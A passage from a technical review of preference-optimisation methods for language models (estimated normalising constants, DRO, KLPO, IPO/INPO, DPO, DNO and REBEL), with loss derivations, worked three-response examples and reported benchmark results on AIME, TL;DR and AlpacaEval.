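When no response is correct, every target is zero under both methods and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When exactly one is correct, both methods compare it with fifteen incorrect responses and set its target at 10, which would raise its probability about 22,000-fold. For each incorrect response, the estimated constant gives a target of −7.29, which would cut its probability by a factor of about 1,500, while the mean-score target would roughly halve it.

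The estimate of −7.29 is close to the −7.01 that the exact update would give. But the exact update lowers the probability of incorrect answers while raising that of every correct answer, and this sample contains only one correct answer and fifteen incorrect ones. The estimated targets in the group sum to −99, so the regression mainly lowers the probability of whatever the model just wrote, without determining where that probability goes. Under the mean-score method, the targets in a group always sum to zero.

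The difference between the constants also affects the noise in the gradient. At the first step of a round, the gradient from one response is proportional to (η s(y) − c)∇log π(y|x). The constant c does not change the gradient's expected value, for the same reason that the second response was a harmless baseline in a pair loss, but it does change the gradient's size. If the gradients of different log-probabilities have similar magnitudes, the expected squared size is proportional to the average of (η s(y) − c)². On the mathematics problem, that average is 4.75 for the mean-score constant and 47 for the true log Z, so the correct constant makes the first step's gradient about ten times noisier by this measure. Wu and colleagues argue that their constant acts as a variance-reducing baseline and need not be exact. That holds at the first step, but after the policy moves away from π_t, the constant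 affects where training ends up.

Xu and colleagues formalise the trade-off between speed and robustness by bounding how far a fitted round falls short of its ideal version. The bound sums the errors from limited samples, incomplete optimisation and inaccurate targets, then multiplies the total by a factor that grows with the largest log-ratio. For large η, estimating the constant takes roughly 1/p samples before the target error becomes manageable. The mathematics problem therefore needs about 20 samples, so a group of 16 is too small. With fewer samples than required, the squared error can be of order η². The mean-score method needs fewer samples because the sampling error in an average reward does not grow exponentially with η.

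Above that threshold the ranking can reverse, because the squared error of the estimated constant falls to about (1 − p)/(pn), while the corresponding bound for the mean-score method depends on η² and can be much larger when successes are common. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting η to each prompt's success rate but leave this for later work. Their analysis assumes that the model class can represent each method's ideal policy and that all log-ratios are bounded. It compares upper bounds, so it does not prove which method has the smaller error in any particular run. Their simulations were consistent with the bounds, however. With η = 20 and success rates between 1% and 20%, averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated constant had much larger target errors when both the success rate and the number of samples were low.

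### Training runs on mathematics problems

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, then took 16 gradient steps on batches of 32 prompts. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which has the same effect on the update as using 0/1 rewards and doubling η. They trained the 7B model for 495 rounds and the 30B model for 300.

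The evaluation used the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem. The main baseline was GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group and limits how far probability ratios can affect the gradient. GSPO is a variant that applies this limit to whole responses instead of single tokens. The on-policy baseline generated new responses for every gradient step.

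| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| 7B | GSPO | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| 7B | On-policy gradient | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| 7B | Mean-score regression, η = 200 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| 7B | Mean-score regression, η = 100 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| 7B | Mean-score regression, η = 50 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| 30B | GRPO | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
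| 30B | GSPO | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
| 30B | Mean-score regression, η = 100 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| 30B | Mean-score regression, η = 10 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

The regression beat GRPO by about 6 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. These margins are weak evidence about the constant, because GRPO differs in several other ways. On the 7B model, using fresh responses was enough to bring a policy gradient within about a point of the regression, and on the 30B model GSPO matched the regression. The regression's clearer advantage over the on-policy method was speed. It took less than a quarter of the time per token because it generated responses in large batches. Differences of a point or two may be noise, because each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, the scores have no error bars, and the 7B results go down and then up again as η falls.

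Xu and colleagues replaced the mean score with the leave-one-out estimate of log Z(x) and kept the rest of the loss. Training on the 7B model became highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much smaller η than the values that worked with the mean score. At the end of each round, the most negative log-ratios were further below zero with the estimated constant than with the mean score. This means the estimate led to larger reductions in probability, as the targets in the 16-response table would suggest.

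Unlike the theory, the code for these runs divides each response's squared error by its length in tokens. This would not change the solution with the true log Z(x), since every error can be zero at once. But the errors cannot all be zero with the mean-score constant, so the weighting affects how large each response's error is. The subtraction becomes κρ(y) times the response's length, so long responses fall further below their targets than short ones. The chi-squared formula therefore describes the loss that Xu and colleagues analyse, but only approximates the one they trained with.

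Huang and colleagues view the estimated constant more favourably. For policies that apply a softmax to a linear function of fixed features, they prove that both versions converge to a near-optimal policy. The number of samples and gradient steps needed depends on how often the starting model already produces optimal responses. Stronger regularisation (a smaller η) controls the bias of the mean, while more responses per prompt control the error of the estimate. They also name two methods from 2026, OAPL and KARL, that use the estimated constant. The collapse that Xu and colleagues saw is therefore better evidence against estimating log Z(x) from 16 responses at a large step size than against estimating it at all.

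### Learning the constant with a second network

The normalising constant cannot be estimated from a group of responses when each prompt has only one. Most user feedback takes this form. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for it called Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), in which a second network, the value function V(x), predicts log Z(x)/η from the prompt. Both networks train on the same squared loss, which in our notation is L_c with c(x) = ηV(x). DRO makes a single pass from a fixed starting model, which replaces π_t in the log-ratio, and uses existing data, so the responses may come from another sampler.

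Richemond and colleagues prove that the exact update, paired with the true constant, is the only joint minimum if the sampler and the starting model assign positive probability to the same responses. The proof is the normalisation argument from the pairwise case. Training needs no constraint linking the two networks.

They also work out what happens if V(x) is wrong and stays fixed. The fitted policy then satisfies

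log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = η s(y) − η[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] [V^π(x) − V(x)] + constant,

where μ is the sampler and V^π is the value that would best fit the policy π. The correction again grows with a probability ratio. If the responses come from π_t and V(x) is the mean score, η[V^π(x) − V(x)] is κ, and the formula reduces to the one Xu and colleagues solved two years later with the Lambert W function.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, another method for single responses, which assumes that all prompts in a batch share one normalising constant. They trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and used the PaLM 2 language model to judge the results. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. The value function may not explain all of DRO's advantage, because KTO was given only whether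 each reward was above or below the batch average, while DRO used the reward itself.

Comparing versions of DRO better isolates the effect of the constant. In a shorter training run, DRO with separate policy and value networks beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. Using a single value for the whole batch lowered this to 72.1%, and using one network for both the policy and the value lowered it to between 55% and 58%. Raising the value network's learning rate helped slightly.

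The uniqueness theorem assumes the sampler's full distribution, so it does not cover a risk that arises with only one response per prompt. On a finite dataset, a flexible value network could memorise each prompt's reward and set V(x) equal to it, which would make the loss zero with the policy unchanged. DRO therefore depends on the value network generalising across similar prompts instead of fitting each one. The experiments did not isolate this risk, since the same prompt could appear in the UltraFeedback data with several different responses.

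### Letting the constant follow the policy

The remaining approach recalculates the constant as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues describe trajectory balance, which Bartoldson and colleagues adapted to language models in 2025, as replacing log Z(x) with the group average of the other terms in the loss. This is the mean, over the responses to the prompt, of η s(y) minus the log-ratio. The method treats this mean as a fixed number during differentiation. Doing so does not change the gradient, because subtracting the mean makes the errors sum to zero. The gradient is therefore the same as that of the all-pairs loss, up to a fixed factor.

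Zhang's method, KLPO, starts from the same idea of choosing, for each policy, the constant that minimises the loss, which statisticians call profiling. This constant is the sum of η times the mean score and KL(π_t‖π), and it is also implicit in the pair loss. The mean-score method therefore amounts to dropping the KL term. Keeping that term removes the bias, but it is difficult to measure because it is an average over complete responses, and one response cannot provide both an estimate of that average and a deviation from it.

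KLPO avoids this by applying the regression to single tokens. Each token's score is its advantage, which is the expected final reward after choosing it minus the expected final reward before. Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so the mean-score term vanishes and the constant is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over the next token. A language model computes both distributions in full at every position. Estimating advantages normally requires another network, but Zhang proves that the final reward of a complete response can replace them in the gradient. KLPO therefore needs only one response per prompt and doesn't need a value network or an estimate of log Z(x).

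However, the token-level target is a different policy from the response-level one. Suppose a response begins with token A or token B, each with probability ½. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. With η = 10, the exact response-level update raises the probability of B to 98.7%, because the successful continuation of B has the largest exponential weight. At the token level, A and B have the same expected reward, so their advantages are zero and their probabilities stay at ½. The token-level update changes only the probabilities of the tokens after B, in favour of the successful continuation. It raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the response-level update. Zhang gives the general condition: the token-level targets multiply to give the response-level target only if the constants accumulated over the tokens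 are the same for every response.

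## From win rates to binary labels: the IPO and DPO losses

The win rate w_t(y) averages over all the responses the current policy could write, but a judge normally reads just two responses and picks one. Estimating w_t(y) directly takes many such comparisons for every response, but a squared loss makes this estimate unnecessary. If both responses are drawn independently from π_t, training the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed number leads to the same policy as fitting every gap to the true difference in win rates.

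### Replacing the win rate with a constant

The loss goes back to identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a fixed dataset. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turned it into a method for repeated rounds, INPO. In its simplest form, the algorithm draws y and y′ from π_t, asks the judge which is the winner y_w and which the loser y_l, and minimises

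L_bin(π) = E[(gap_π(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²].

(The paper's η is the inverse of the step size used here, so it prints the constant as 1/(2η).)

To see why this works, write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)], so that the gap between y and y′ is ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). Let z be 1 if y wins and −1 if y′ wins. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their gap, so the winner-minus-loser gap is z times the gap between y and y′. Since z² = 1, expanding the square gives

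L_bin(π) = E[gap_π(y,y′)²] − η E[z gap_π(y,y′)] + η²/4.

For a given pair, z averages to 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1. Now hold y fixed and average over its opponents. They come from π_t, so P(y ≻ y′) averages to w_t(y), and the ℓ(y) part of the gap contributes E[ℓ(y)(2w_t(y) − 1)]. The −ℓ(y′) part contributes the same amount, because y′ wins exactly when y loses. Together,

E[z gap_π(y,y′)] = 4 E[ℓ(y)(w_t(y) − ½)].

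Compare this with the loss that uses the true win rates,

L_win(π) = E[(gap_π(y,y′) − η[w_t(y) − w_t(y′)])²].

Its cross term is −2η times the average of the gap multiplied by the win-rate difference. Since the average win rate is ½, that comes to −4η E[ℓ(y)(w_t(y) − ½)], exactly as in L_bin. The squared gaps also agree, and the remaining terms do not involve π:

L_bin(π) = L_win(π) + η²/4 − 2η² Var(w_t).

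The two losses differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so they have the same minimiser even if the model class cannot represent the target. If the model class can represent the target and π_t gives every response positive probability, the minimiser is the exact update.

The ½ is easier to understand by comparing one response with all the others. Each win contributes a target of η/2 and each loss contributes −η/2. A response that wins 52% of the time therefore has an average target of 0.04 × η/2, or 0.02η, which is η times its advantage over the average win rate. With independent draws from π_t, a target of η would double every fitted gap, giving an update with step size 2η. That larger target can seem natural because the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, and Wu and colleagues use it when they write IPO's loss as (u − v − 1)², the formula discussed earlier.

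Later papers reuse the identity. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the proof and notes that it requires the two responses to be independent draws from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that its two losses differ by a constant, using the bias–variance identity, under which the squared error against a noisy label equals the squared error against the label's mean plus the label's variance.

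The full version of INPO adds a permanent pull towards a fixed reference policy π_ref. If λ is the weight of that pull (τ in the paper), the target policy becomes

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(ηλ) π_t(y|x)^(1−ηλ) exp(η w_t(y)).

The gap then measures change from a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities under π_t and the reference policy, instead of from π_t alone. The constant η/2 stays the same. The experiments used ηλ = 1/3, which gives the reference policy a third of the weight in every round.

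*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ONPO, a method that fits two policies to each batch of comparisons. The first, an auxiliary policy, starts from the previous auxiliary policy. The second starts from the new auxiliary policy and learns from the same comparisons, on the assumption that win rates will change little by the next round. Both regressions use η/2, although neither measures the gap from the policy that generated the responses. The identity allows this because it requires only that the responses come from the policy whose win rates define the update.

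### What the regression does with cyclic preferences

In the three-response example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.7. With η = 10, every comparison has a target of 5 or −5, so the average target for each pair is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. No policy can meet all three average targets, because the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero and these targets sum to 6. The least-squares fit is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

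| Pair | Share of draws | Average target | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a minus b | 30% | 2 | 0.8 |
| b minus c | 12% | 2 | −1.0 |
| c minus a | 20% | 2 | 0.2 |

(The other 38% of draws contain the same response twice and have no effect on the fit.)

Up to a constant, the fitted log-ratios are 0.2 for a, −0.6 for b and 0.4 for c, which are 10 times the centred win rates of 0.02, −0.06 and 0.04. Normalisation subtracts 0.071 from each, giving the log-ratios of the exact update. The regression cuts the odds of b against c by a factor of 2.7, even though b wins 70% of their direct comparisons. This is correct for this update because b usually loses to a, its most frequent opponent.

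But the labels are very noisy. The loss starts the round at η²/4 = 25, and the exact update lowers it only to 24.68, so the signal is about 1.3% of the initial loss. Reducing the standard error of response a's win rate to 0.02, the size of its advantage, takes roughly 600 comparisons with random opponents. Even if the judge ranked a large number of equally likely responses in a strict order, the exact update would leave a third of the initial loss. A training loss that barely falls is therefore not evidence that the regression has failed.

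A loss near zero would be more worrying. The identity depends on averaging over many opponents, but a dataset of long responses usually contains each response only once. A flexible network could fit every label, giving each winner a gap of exactly η/2 over its loser. If a won its only comparison with c, the fitted gap would be 5 instead of −0.2. Averaging then happens only if the network treats similar responses and prompts alike.

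### When the identity fails

The original IPO objective has a fixed opponent μ. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) presents it, the method maximises the probability of beating μ minus a KL penalty for leaving π_ref. If both responses in every pair come from μ, the squared loss with constant η/2 recovers

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(η w_μ(y)),

where w_μ(y) is the win rate against μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the case in which μ is the reference policy itself. With π_ref = μ = π_t, this is the self-play update.

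With any other μ, the regression solves a different problem. Suppose the starting policy is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the comparisons come from a dataset in which a, b and c are equally common. Every response then wins half its comparisons, so the best fit leaves the policy unchanged, even though c beats that policy 54% of the time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampler and the reference policy, which makes it possible to study the sampler's effect separately. If one response comes from π_t and the other from μ, the fit blends win rates against both policies, in proportions that vary by response.

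Gao and colleagues avoid this restriction by sampling a third response, y″, from π_t and comparing both y and y′ with it. The target for the gap between y and y′ becomes η[P(y ≻ y″) − P(y′ ≻ y″)]. Averaged over y″, this equals η times the difference in win rates, wherever y and y′ came from. (Their preference scores run from −1 to 1, which doubles the step.) With binary verdicts, this method needs two comparisons instead of one, and when most comparisons are close to coin flips, its target has about twice the variance of the ±η/2 target.

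Selecting pairs by rank also distorts the fitted gap. Developers often generate several responses and train only on the best and worst, because a clear contrast seems more informative. Suppose two responses are equally likely and the better one wins 60% of comparisons. Their win rates are 0.55 and 0.45, so the exact gap is 0.1η. Random pairs give this gap because the winner varies between comparisons. If a careful ranking always places the better response first, all the labels agree and the fitted gap is η/2, five times too large.

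Selection can also make the gap too small. If the judge follows a strict order over many equally likely responses, the best and worst of eight differ in win rate by 7/9 on average, so the exact gap averages about 0.78η, but the regression still uses a target of η/2. Changing the step size therefore cannot correct for selection in general. (Selection also changes which responses the data cover, a separate problem.)

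INPO's experiments used selected pairs. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses and ran a knockout tournament with a preference model. They then compared the overall winner and loser again, and kept the pair for training only if the winner won again. This takes 11 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. The experiments used a setting equivalent to η = 200, so every selected pair had a target gap of 100. The proof does not apply to pairs selected this way. SPPO also trains on the best and worst of its samples, but it uses an estimated win rate as the target for each, so a narrow advantage isn't treated as a certain win.

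A fixed set of labelled pairs can also distort the result by leaving out some comparisons. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers three responses where the data show y₃ beating y₂ and y₂ beating y₁. With only these two pairs, IPO fits a gap of η/2 to each, so the gap between y₃ and y₁ is η. If the data also show y₃ beating y₁, which the other two pairs already imply, and all three pairs have equal weight, the two smaller gaps shrink to η/3 and the largest to 2η/3.

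The paper treats this sensitivity as a difference between IPO and a "pessimistic" variant of DPO, whose solution barely changed. The mirror-descent view suggests instead that the error came from the missing pair. If the three responses start out equally likely and the judge always follows this order, their win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The exact gaps are then η/3, η/3 and 2η/3, and IPO recovers them when trained on all three pairs.

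### The logistic loss

DPO replaces the square with the logistic loss that statisticians use to predict binary outcomes. Applied in each round with π_t as the reference, it is

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β gap_π(y_w, y_l))].

Here β is the DPO coefficient, and σ(β gap_π(y,y′)) is the model's implied probability that y beats y′.

For one pair, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the gap is

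β[σ(β gap_π(y,y′)) − P(y ≻ y′)].

Changing ℓ(y) alone moves the gap between y and every opponent by the same amount. At the minimum, the derivatives must therefore average to zero over opponents. If both responses are independent draws from π_t, this means that for every y,

E[σ(β gap_π(y,y′))] = w_t(y),

where the average is over y′ from π_t. DPO thus matches each response's average modelled win probability to its actual win rate. This holds with or without a hidden reward, provided the model can adjust each response separately.

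The squared loss gives the same condition, with the line ½ + gap/η in place of the sigmoid. When the gap is near zero, σ(β gap) is approximately ½ + β gap/4, so the line and the sigmoid nearly agree there if η = 4/β. In the three-response example, β = 0.4 corresponds to η = 10, and solving the DPO condition numerically gives probabilities of 0.569, 0.152 and 0.279, each within about 0.001 of the exact update. DPO's usual derivation assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, but the error is small for this cycle because the win rates are close to ½.

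The exact gap and the gap DPO fits diverge when one response is much better than the other. With only two possible responses, their win rates differ by p − ½, where p is the probability that the first beats the second. The exact gap is therefore η(p − ½), while DPO fits log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

| Probability that the first response wins | Win-rate update, η = 10 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
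| 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | unbounded |

If one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no finite minimiser. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports, as a main argument for IPO, that DPO overfits nearly deterministic preferences and ignores the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term, while IPO's objective uses a preference probability, which cannot exceed one.

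The problem also arises when the true preference is weak but the dataset contains only one comparison of the pair. Even if the winner would lose 40% of repeated comparisons, the dataset records only its win, and the DPO term for that pair doesn't limit the gap. The squared loss is minimized at a gap of η/2, which is finite but may still be far too large, as in the single comparison between a and c.

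At the first gradient step of a round, all gaps are zero, so the IPO and DPO gradients differ only by a constant factor. Both losses push the winner up and the loser down, with a gradient of −η times the gradient of the gap for IPO and −β/2 times it for DPO. As the gap widens, DPO's push weakens but keeps its direction, while IPO's reverses once the gap passes η/2. How much the two final policies differ therefore depends on how long training continues.

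### DPO as an update on rewards

DPO's unbounded gaps are errors only if the win rate is the intended score. Suppose instead that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a hidden reward r. Setting

gap_π(y,y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)]/β

then matches the preference probability for every pair. This is the exact mirror-descent update with the hidden reward as the score and η = 1/β. It does not require both responses to come from π_t. Any sampler will do if its pairs link all the responses, because every pairwise target can be met at once. This is the reading behind DPO's original derivation.

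The factor of 4 in the win-rate version comes from the slope of the sigmoid. Near a tie, a reward difference of 0.4 changes the probability of winning by only about 0.1, so the step in a win-rate update must be four times as large to produce the same gap. For larger differences, no choice of step makes the two updates agree everywhere. For example, if two responses have rewards that differ by 4, the better one wins 98.2% of the time. With β = 1, DPO fits a gap of 4, while the two-response win-rate update with η = 4 fits a gap of only 1.9.

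Under Bradley–Terry, an infinite reward gap is correct for a response that truly always wins, because no finite gap gives a win probability of 1. But a finite dataset isn't enough to tell whether a response always wins or only did so by chance in the sample. If the preferences form a cycle, the pairwise targets conflict, and the solution again depends on which pairs the sampler produces.

### DNO's cross-entropy loss and its practical substitute

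A logistic loss can also recover the win-rate update exactly if its labels are numerical instead of binary. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the difference in win rates, Δ = w_t(y) − w_t(y′), and convert it into a soft label σ(Δ). Their method, DNO, minimises the cross-entropy

−σ(Δ) log σ(gap_π(y,y′)/η) − σ(−Δ) log σ(−gap_π(y,y′)/η).

For each pair, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the label, which requires gap_π(y,y′) = ηΔ. The sigmoid appears in both the prediction and the label, so it cancels, and using it doesn't assume that the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model. Each target is a difference between two responses' win rates, so the targets are mutually consistent. The sampler can therefore be any policy or dataset that covers the responses.

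DNO, however, needs the win rates that INPO avoids estimating. Rosset and colleagues consider accurate estimates unrealistic in practice, and their implementation uses the ordinary DPO loss on selected pairs. It samples several responses from the current policy, adds one from a stronger model, ranks them by estimated win rate, and keeps pairs with a large difference in rank. The loss treats the higher-ranked response in each pair as certain to win.

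The paper acknowledges the mismatch. Replacing σ(Δ) with a label of 1 is exact only if Δ is infinite. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and the soft label is at most σ(1), about 0.73. The paper proposes multiplying the win rates by a constant c and dividing the predicted gap by η/c instead of η. This leaves the exact solution unchanged while bringing the soft labels closer to 1. A large c worsens its bound on the sampling error, so the paper combines a moderate c with large-margin pairs.

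Suppose Δ = 0.8 and c = 5. The soft label is σ(4), or 0.982, which is close to 1. When the gap is halfway to its target, the prediction is 0.881. The difference between label and prediction, which sets the size of the gradient, is then 0.101 with the soft label and 0.119 with the hard one, so the hard label is a reasonable approximation at that stage. At the target, the soft label's gradient is zero, but the hard label's gradient still widens the gap.

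The practical loss therefore moves the policy in roughly the right direction but does not stop it at the right point. DNO's finite-sample guarantee covers the cross-entropy loss with soft labels, so it does not extend to the practical loss used in training. Including a stronger model's response also changes the opponents, so the ranking no longer estimates win rates against π_t alone.

### Testing the value of numerical scores

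Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with iterative DPO in the same training pipeline. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Both methods drew two summaries per prompt from the current policy and used the same reward model, but iterative DPO reduced the difference between the two rewards to a binary label and used the logistic loss.

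GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. The results are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations in parentheses. The KL column gives the distance from the model before preference training.

| Model | Method | Win rate, % | Reward-model score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2 (1.34) | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1 (1.35) | 1.84 | 32.6 |
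| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1 (1.41) | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2 (1.32) | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL's advantage of 7 to 8 points is well outside the variation between runs. It is consistent with binary labels losing information, since a summary that scores 2.0 against 1.4 gets the same label as one that scores 2.0 against −1.0. But the experiment changed both the label and the shape of the loss, so separating their effects would require another version that fits binary labels by least squares, as INPO does. REBEL also moved somewhat further from the starting model, which could account for part of its higher reward.

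At 2.8 billion parameters, PPO and iterative DPO both had a reward-model score of 2.37, yet GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the human ones in 67.4% of comparisons, about four percentage points more than for iterative DPO. A method can therefore raise its win rate without raising the reward it optimises, so some of REBEL's margin may come from something other than a more accurate fit to the update.

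In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round with each loss on the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to general instructions, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons and DPO won 44.9% after a correction for response length. Without the correction, REBEL won 41.8% and DPO won 41.6%. Numerical scores helped much less here than in the summarisation runs.

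Wu and colleagues tested a different kind of label noise by varying the number of responses SPPO used to estimate each win rate. Both versions trained on the best and worst of five responses per prompt. One version estimated win rates against all five, as in the main experiments. The other used only the selected two, so the winner's estimated win rate was the average of ½ (a tie with itself) and its probability of beating the loser.

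After three rounds, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 28.3% with two responses and 28.5% with five. The uncorrected rates were 28.2% and 31.0%. The five-response model wrote longer answers, averaging 2,163 characters against 1,961. This may explain the larger uncorrected difference, because the benchmark's judge tends to rate longer answers higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates.

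That robustness is only limited evidence about binary labels, because the preference model supplied probabilities rather than single verdicts, and both versions used all five responses to choose the training pair. SPPO's large step size also makes many targets unreachable, so the experiment mainly shows that the method tolerates errors that don't change the direction of the update.

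## Which responses are sampled and what the fit leaves uncovered

In principle, it should not matter which responses the model trains on. Zhang proves that a squared loss on the log-ratio equation, with the correct normalising constant, has the same minimiser under any sampling distribution. The sampler must be able to produce every response, and the target policy must be realisable. Each response contributes one equation, and if a single policy satisfies them all, counting some equations more often than others does not change the answer. (The losses with binary labels are an exception, because their fixed targets depend on both responses coming from π_t.)

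Neither condition holds in practice. A training batch contains only a few of the roughly 10^450 possible 100-token responses, and the network's shared weights may be unable to represent the target.

Suppose the network in the three-response example cannot tell b from c, so any update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the target is not realisable. The model then has one adjustable number, the gap between a and the other two responses. The exact update has a gap of 0.8 over b and −0.2 over c, and the least-squares fit is an average of the two, weighted by how often each pair is sampled. If the pairs come from π_t, (a, b) appears 1.5 times as often as (a, c), the fitted gap is 0.4, and the probability of a rises from 0.5 to 0.60. If the scores and target stay the same but the pairs come from a sampler with probabilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, (a, c) appears nine times as often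 as (a, b), the fitted gap is −0.1, and the probability of a falls to 0.475.

### The coverage coefficient

Even a realisable target leaves some error after training on finite data, and a low average error under the sampler does not guarantee a low error elsewhere. The coverage coefficient measures how much worse it can get. For a sampler μ and a comparison policy π, it is

C(μ→π) = max_{x,y} π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

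For any non-negative error e(y), such as a squared residual, the average under π equals the average of [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] e(y) under μ, which is at most C(μ→π) times the average of e(y) under μ.

In the three-response example, suppose the sampler is the current policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the comparison policy is the exact update, (0.569, 0.153, 0.278). The ratios of comparison to sampler probability are 1.14, 0.51 and 1.39, and the coefficient is the largest of these, 1.39. If the comparison policy always wrote c instead, the coefficient would be 1/0.2 = 5. If the sampler never wrote c, the coefficient would be infinite for either comparison policy, and the loss would contain no information about c.

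The average loss can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. If the sampler writes a response once in a thousand draws, a squared error of 9 on that response adds only 0.009 to the average loss. If the average were taken over a policy that always writes that response, the loss would be 9.

For long texts, the coefficient depends heavily on the comparison policy. If that policy always writes one particular 500-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the coefficient is e^500, which makes the bound useless. For the mathematics problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a comparison policy could instead write only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the model does. Each correct solution would then be 20 times as likely as before, so the coefficient would be 20. A sampler can therefore cover good behaviour well even if it is very unlikely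 to produce any particular response.

### Why REBEL draws from the current policy

REBEL samples one response in each pair from the current policy π_t and the other from a base distribution μ. Let d(y) be a response's fitted log-ratio divided by η, minus its reward. If the fit were exact, d(y) would be the same for every response to a given prompt.

To improve towards a better policy π*, the fit has to capture how much more reward π* earns than π_t. Its error on that quantity is the average of d(y*) − d(y), with y* drawn from π* and y from π_t. The relevant pairs therefore contain one response from each policy. Nobody can sample from π*, so μ stands in for it, but π_t is available. If the mean squared error on the training pairs is ε, in units of reward, then the error in the comparison is at most

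√(C(μ→π*) ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.22 for a coefficient of 5 and 0.45 for a coefficient of 20, on a scale where rewards might run from 0 to 1.

If another sampler ν replaces π_t, Gao and colleagues note that the bound gains an extra coefficient, the largest value of π_t(y|x)/ν(y|x). Sampling uniformly over all 100-token responses covers every response, but the coefficient can approach 10^450 when π_t concentrates on a few of them. An earlier algorithm based on the natural policy gradient sampled its actions uniformly, so the data it needed grew with the number of actions. REBEL avoids this because a language model can answer the same prompt twice, once for each distribution the bound requires.

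### Best-of-N against worst-of-N pairs

In some experiments, Gao and colleagues instead paired the best and worst of five responses from the current policy. In the three-response example, scoring by win rate ranks c first, a second and b third. The selected responses then have the following distributions.

| Response | Current policy | Best of five | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.168 |
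| b | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.832 |
| c | 0.200 | 0.672 | 0.0003 |

Sampling the best of five responses covers good policies much better. For the policy that always writes c, the coverage coefficient falls from 5 to 1.5. Pairing the best of five with the worst also widens the score gap. If many responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random responses differ by 1/3 on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2/3. A wider gap is easier to distinguish from errors in the reward model.

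The worst of five, however, represents the current policy poorly. Gao and colleagues say that it still covers π_t, which is true in that no probability is zero. But c is 625 times less likely to be the worst of five than to be drawn from π_t, so the additional coefficient is 625. That figure overstates the error in this example because it comes from pairs in which both responses are c, and those pairs have no error.

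A more serious drawback of selecting the best and worst of many responses is that it leaves few comparisons between good ones. Both members of a random pair come from the better half of the policy's output a quarter of the time. The best and worst of five both come from the better half only when all five responses do, which happens on average for one prompt in 32. Training then concentrates on telling good responses from bad ones and provides little direct evidence about which of the good ones is best.

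REBEL's target is the actual difference in scores, so unlike a fixed binary target, it adjusts to the selected pair and remains correct. Selection therefore changes only the weights in the regression, which matters when the network cannot fit every target. For the network that cannot distinguish b from c, selection raises the fitted gap from 0.4 to 0.48.

Gao and colleagues report that the larger gap helped in their experiments. The size of the benefit is unclear because their chat experiments with unselected pairs used a different base model, reward model and batch size.

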